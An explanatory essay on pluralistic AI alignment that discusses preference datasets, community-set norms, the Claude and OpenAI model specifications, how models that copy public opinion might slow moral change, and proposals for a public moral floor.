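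Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking a single model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each of the four kinds of value. Models trained on ordinary samples, even samples from 21 different models, beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on the deliberately varied samples won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same program chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so these wins establish that the models could learn the difference but don't establish that people would be happier with them.

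The researchers used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree about the same replies. Developers could use the data to serve each group separately or average it into a single score as before.

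### Many local norms instead of one standard

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, reject the search for a single standard. They argue that much alignment work assumes rational people would eventually agree about ethics if they had enough time and information. They doubt this, because many disagreements persist however much people learn or talk. In their view, societies hold together by managing conflict through courts, customs, negotiation and other means, so designers should ask "How can we live together?" rather than which values are correct.

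They propose four design principles: AI systems should take into account the setting they are used in, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, those norms should keep adapting to feedback, and many overlapping authorities should share control. For example, a comedy-writing assistant could make a joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant built on the same model. One company could still supply that model and its basic safety rules, while others adapted it for particular uses.

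If building AI for many values worked, a mistake in one community's norms would not automatically spread to the rest, and outsiders could compare the results. There would also be no single document or setting that a government could seize to lock in everyone's values at once. Leibo and colleagues consider such concentrated power the fundamental danger, whether people or AI systems hold it.

But communities have members who disagree with their norms. An assistant that followed the norms of slaveholding state governments in the American South would have served slavery. Letting the community choose helps only if the people its norms harm have a say, can leave or can appeal to someone outside. Leibo and colleagues accept that outsiders sometimes have to intervene, but don't offer a rule for when intervention is justified. They cite the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation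 as one way a divided society holds together. The supplier of the underlying model would also still be able to overrule any community through its safety rules.

### What developers write down

Two leading developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and explain that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. On pluralism, they ask Claude to act in ways that people from very different traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them.

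Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to refuse to help with "the illegitimate concentration of power", even when the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The writer Doug Belshaw, who quotes this passage, does not think the constitution is bad, but he worries that it works well enough to make people complacent about who should be writing such documents.

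Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution. The document's highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, which also makes it easier to give later models different values. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of amending it. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that the word "constitution" risks obscuring where power over the model lies. A national constitution limits a government that usually can't change it alone, whereas Anthropic wrote this one and can rewrite it. The constitution's title page also lists several Claude models as authors, so one generation of models can influence the text that shapes the next.

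OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as part of an effort to avoid AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised users freedom to debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 revision includes a rule that models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, which is a form of steerable pluralism. The steering follows a fixed order of authority, with OpenAI's own rules ahead of instructions from businesses and users. OpenAI (2025) also promises to keep the document "continuously updated based on feedback", though the company still decides which feedback to accept, and has put it in the public domain so that anyone can reuse it.

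In the DeepMind model of personal assistants, a constitution holds people back permanently only if it never changes, so regular revision matters. But if one company can revise the constitution at will, it pulls users towards whatever that company currently favours.

These are statements of intent, and models often behave differently. No model in the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues came close to covering the full range of views. The pluralism benchmarks also don't test whether a model would refuse to help someone seize power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the published constitution does not apply to the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused, citing limits such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The company's managers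 made that decision, and different managers could have agreed.

### Can a faithful copy freeze opinion?

A distributionally pluralistic model aims to reproduce the opinions people have now. If many people adopt its answers, it can keep a growing minority opinion near its present level of support.

Suppose 5 per cent of people hold a new moral view, and without AI their share would grow by a tenth each year. Now suppose that every year half the population, chosen at random, adopts whatever answer an AI gives, and that the AI gives each answer as often as people did in the latest survey. The new view's share next year is then:

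0.5 × (share in the latest survey) + 0.5 × 1.1 × (share now)

| How often developers update the survey | Time for the view to grow from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|
| No AI influence | 24 years |
| Every year | 47 years |
| Every ten years | About 220 years |
| Never | Never (growth stops at 5.6%) |

All the numbers are invented, and the assumption that half of all people follow the AI each year is extreme. If only one person in twenty did, even a survey that nobody updated would delay the change to about 38 years without stopping it. But the AI in this example favours no side and matches public opinion exactly at the time of each survey. A copy of public opinion can slow change because it reproduces how many people hold a view without the arguments that were changing people's minds.

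The choice of whom to survey also matters. A survey of people living in Britain in 1780 would have omitted nearly everyone enslaved in its colonies. Surveys today omit young children, animals and people not yet born, so an AI that matched the results perfectly would give weight to their interests only if the respondents did.

### Many small echo chambers

Steerable and personalised systems avoid imposing one view on everybody, but they may rarely show people views other than their own. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* broke real online discussions into claims and measured how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell consistently when the user's belief was revealed to the model. An assistant that remembers its user would often have this information.

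Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat personalisation as a separate aim from pluralism. A system could predict what each person wants to hear without telling anyone that others disagree. Its answers would vary greatly across the population, but each person would hear mainly their own side, and the feedback between a model and its users described earlier could occur separately in each group.

Separate groups can sometimes help moral change, because an unpopular idea is easier to develop among sympathisers. Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who belonged to a close religious community, opposed slavery long before most Britons did. But such an idea then has to reach other people. A personalised assistant may help a group develop the idea but hinder its spread, because the assistant is unlikely to mention it to people who have never shown an interest in it.

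### The case for a moral floor

Some existing values may not deserve an AI's support. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and notes that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. A model that represented every population's majority view would endorse many such practices.

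They also argue that serving local preferences can entrench bad institutions. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting jobs through personal connections was common. Using connections is sensible for someone looking for work there, but the practice keeps hiring unfair. An AI that helped millions of people use connections more effectively would make the practice harder to end, even if most of them would prefer a fair system.

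Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no user or community could remove. The AI should aim at competence, meaning help that achieves the user's goal in practice, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If it can't help without breaking one of these limits, it should refuse. They welcome pluralism beyond these standards. An AI should adapt to local language and customs, and present the range of views where reasonable people differ, for example over economic growth and conservation. But it should not treat bribery as acceptable just because it is normal locally.

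One objection is that whoever sets the floor entrenches their own view. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always bring in the moral assumptions of the people who write them. Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but answer that each part can be tested against something other than people's preferences. For example, a statement's accuracy can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its results.

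This answer is strongest for honesty and for ordinary facts. But even facts can depend on whose authority people recognise. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute. A model that confidently picks one side may meet its developer's standard of accuracy while treating a disputed question as settled.

Lawfulness is harder to defend as a neutral limit. From 1850, US federal law required people to return those who had escaped from slavery, so a strict lawfulness rule would have counted against helping them. Kazeev and Phan reply that they use "the rule of law" to mean predictable rules that bind the state as well as citizens, not obedience to every statute. But then someone has to decide which laws an AI may help people break.

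Their floor may also permit some of the practices that motivate it. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would report the evidence that it harms them, which may be enough in that case. But a family that asks for help arranging a marriage strictly within its caste may have no facts wrong and break no law. To refuse, the AI would need a principle about equality, which can't be derived from outside measurement.

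Pluralist proposals in effect have a floor too, since Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer already allows designers to exclude some views. The main advantage of Kazeev and Phan's proposal is that it would make the floor public. Developers would publish each version with reasons, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it.

### What a pluralist system needs to stay open

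Suppose an Overton-pluralistic AI includes only views that at least 10 per cent of people hold. A new moral view with 5 per cent support never appears in its answers. If people learn about most new ideas through AI, the view may never reach 10 per cent, and the AI will get no data on whether the view would have persuaded them. The agent in the two-option example likewise got no more data on option B after it stopped choosing it.

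Lowering the threshold would help, as would admitting views because of the arguments for them, which the definition by Sorensen and colleagues allows when there is suggestive evidence. Developers could also have the assistant include rare views in some answers, much as the bonus for uncertainty made the agent keep trying option B. If an assistant added a rare view to a random one in twenty of its answers on moral questions, someone who asked fifty such questions a year would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Many rare views are rare because they are bad, so the assistant should also tell people how much support a view has and what its critics say.

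The rules themselves need a way to change that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Anyone harmed by a rule should be able to ask for a review, even if they don't use the product. A body the developer doesn't control could hear those requests and publish the reasons for its decisions. Rules on unsettled questions could expire unless that body renewed them, like the temporary laws in the last section.

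If a developer or government can easily change every rule, it can also remove the protections for minorities. The rules that let small groups speak and let outsiders demand a review should therefore be harder to change than the rest. This is a smaller-scale version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox, and the safeguard works only if several independent bodies can block changes to those rules.

Developers could check whether a system stays open to changing values by tracking how it treats views that are gaining support. If a moral view grew from 2 to 6 per cent of the public over five years, researchers could test whether successive models presented it more often and more fairly, and whether people who had not asked about it ever saw it. They could also count how many of the developer's rules changed after an outside challenge. Current benchmarks mostly compare a model with public opinion on a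 single date, so they can't show whether a system follows moral change or holds it back.
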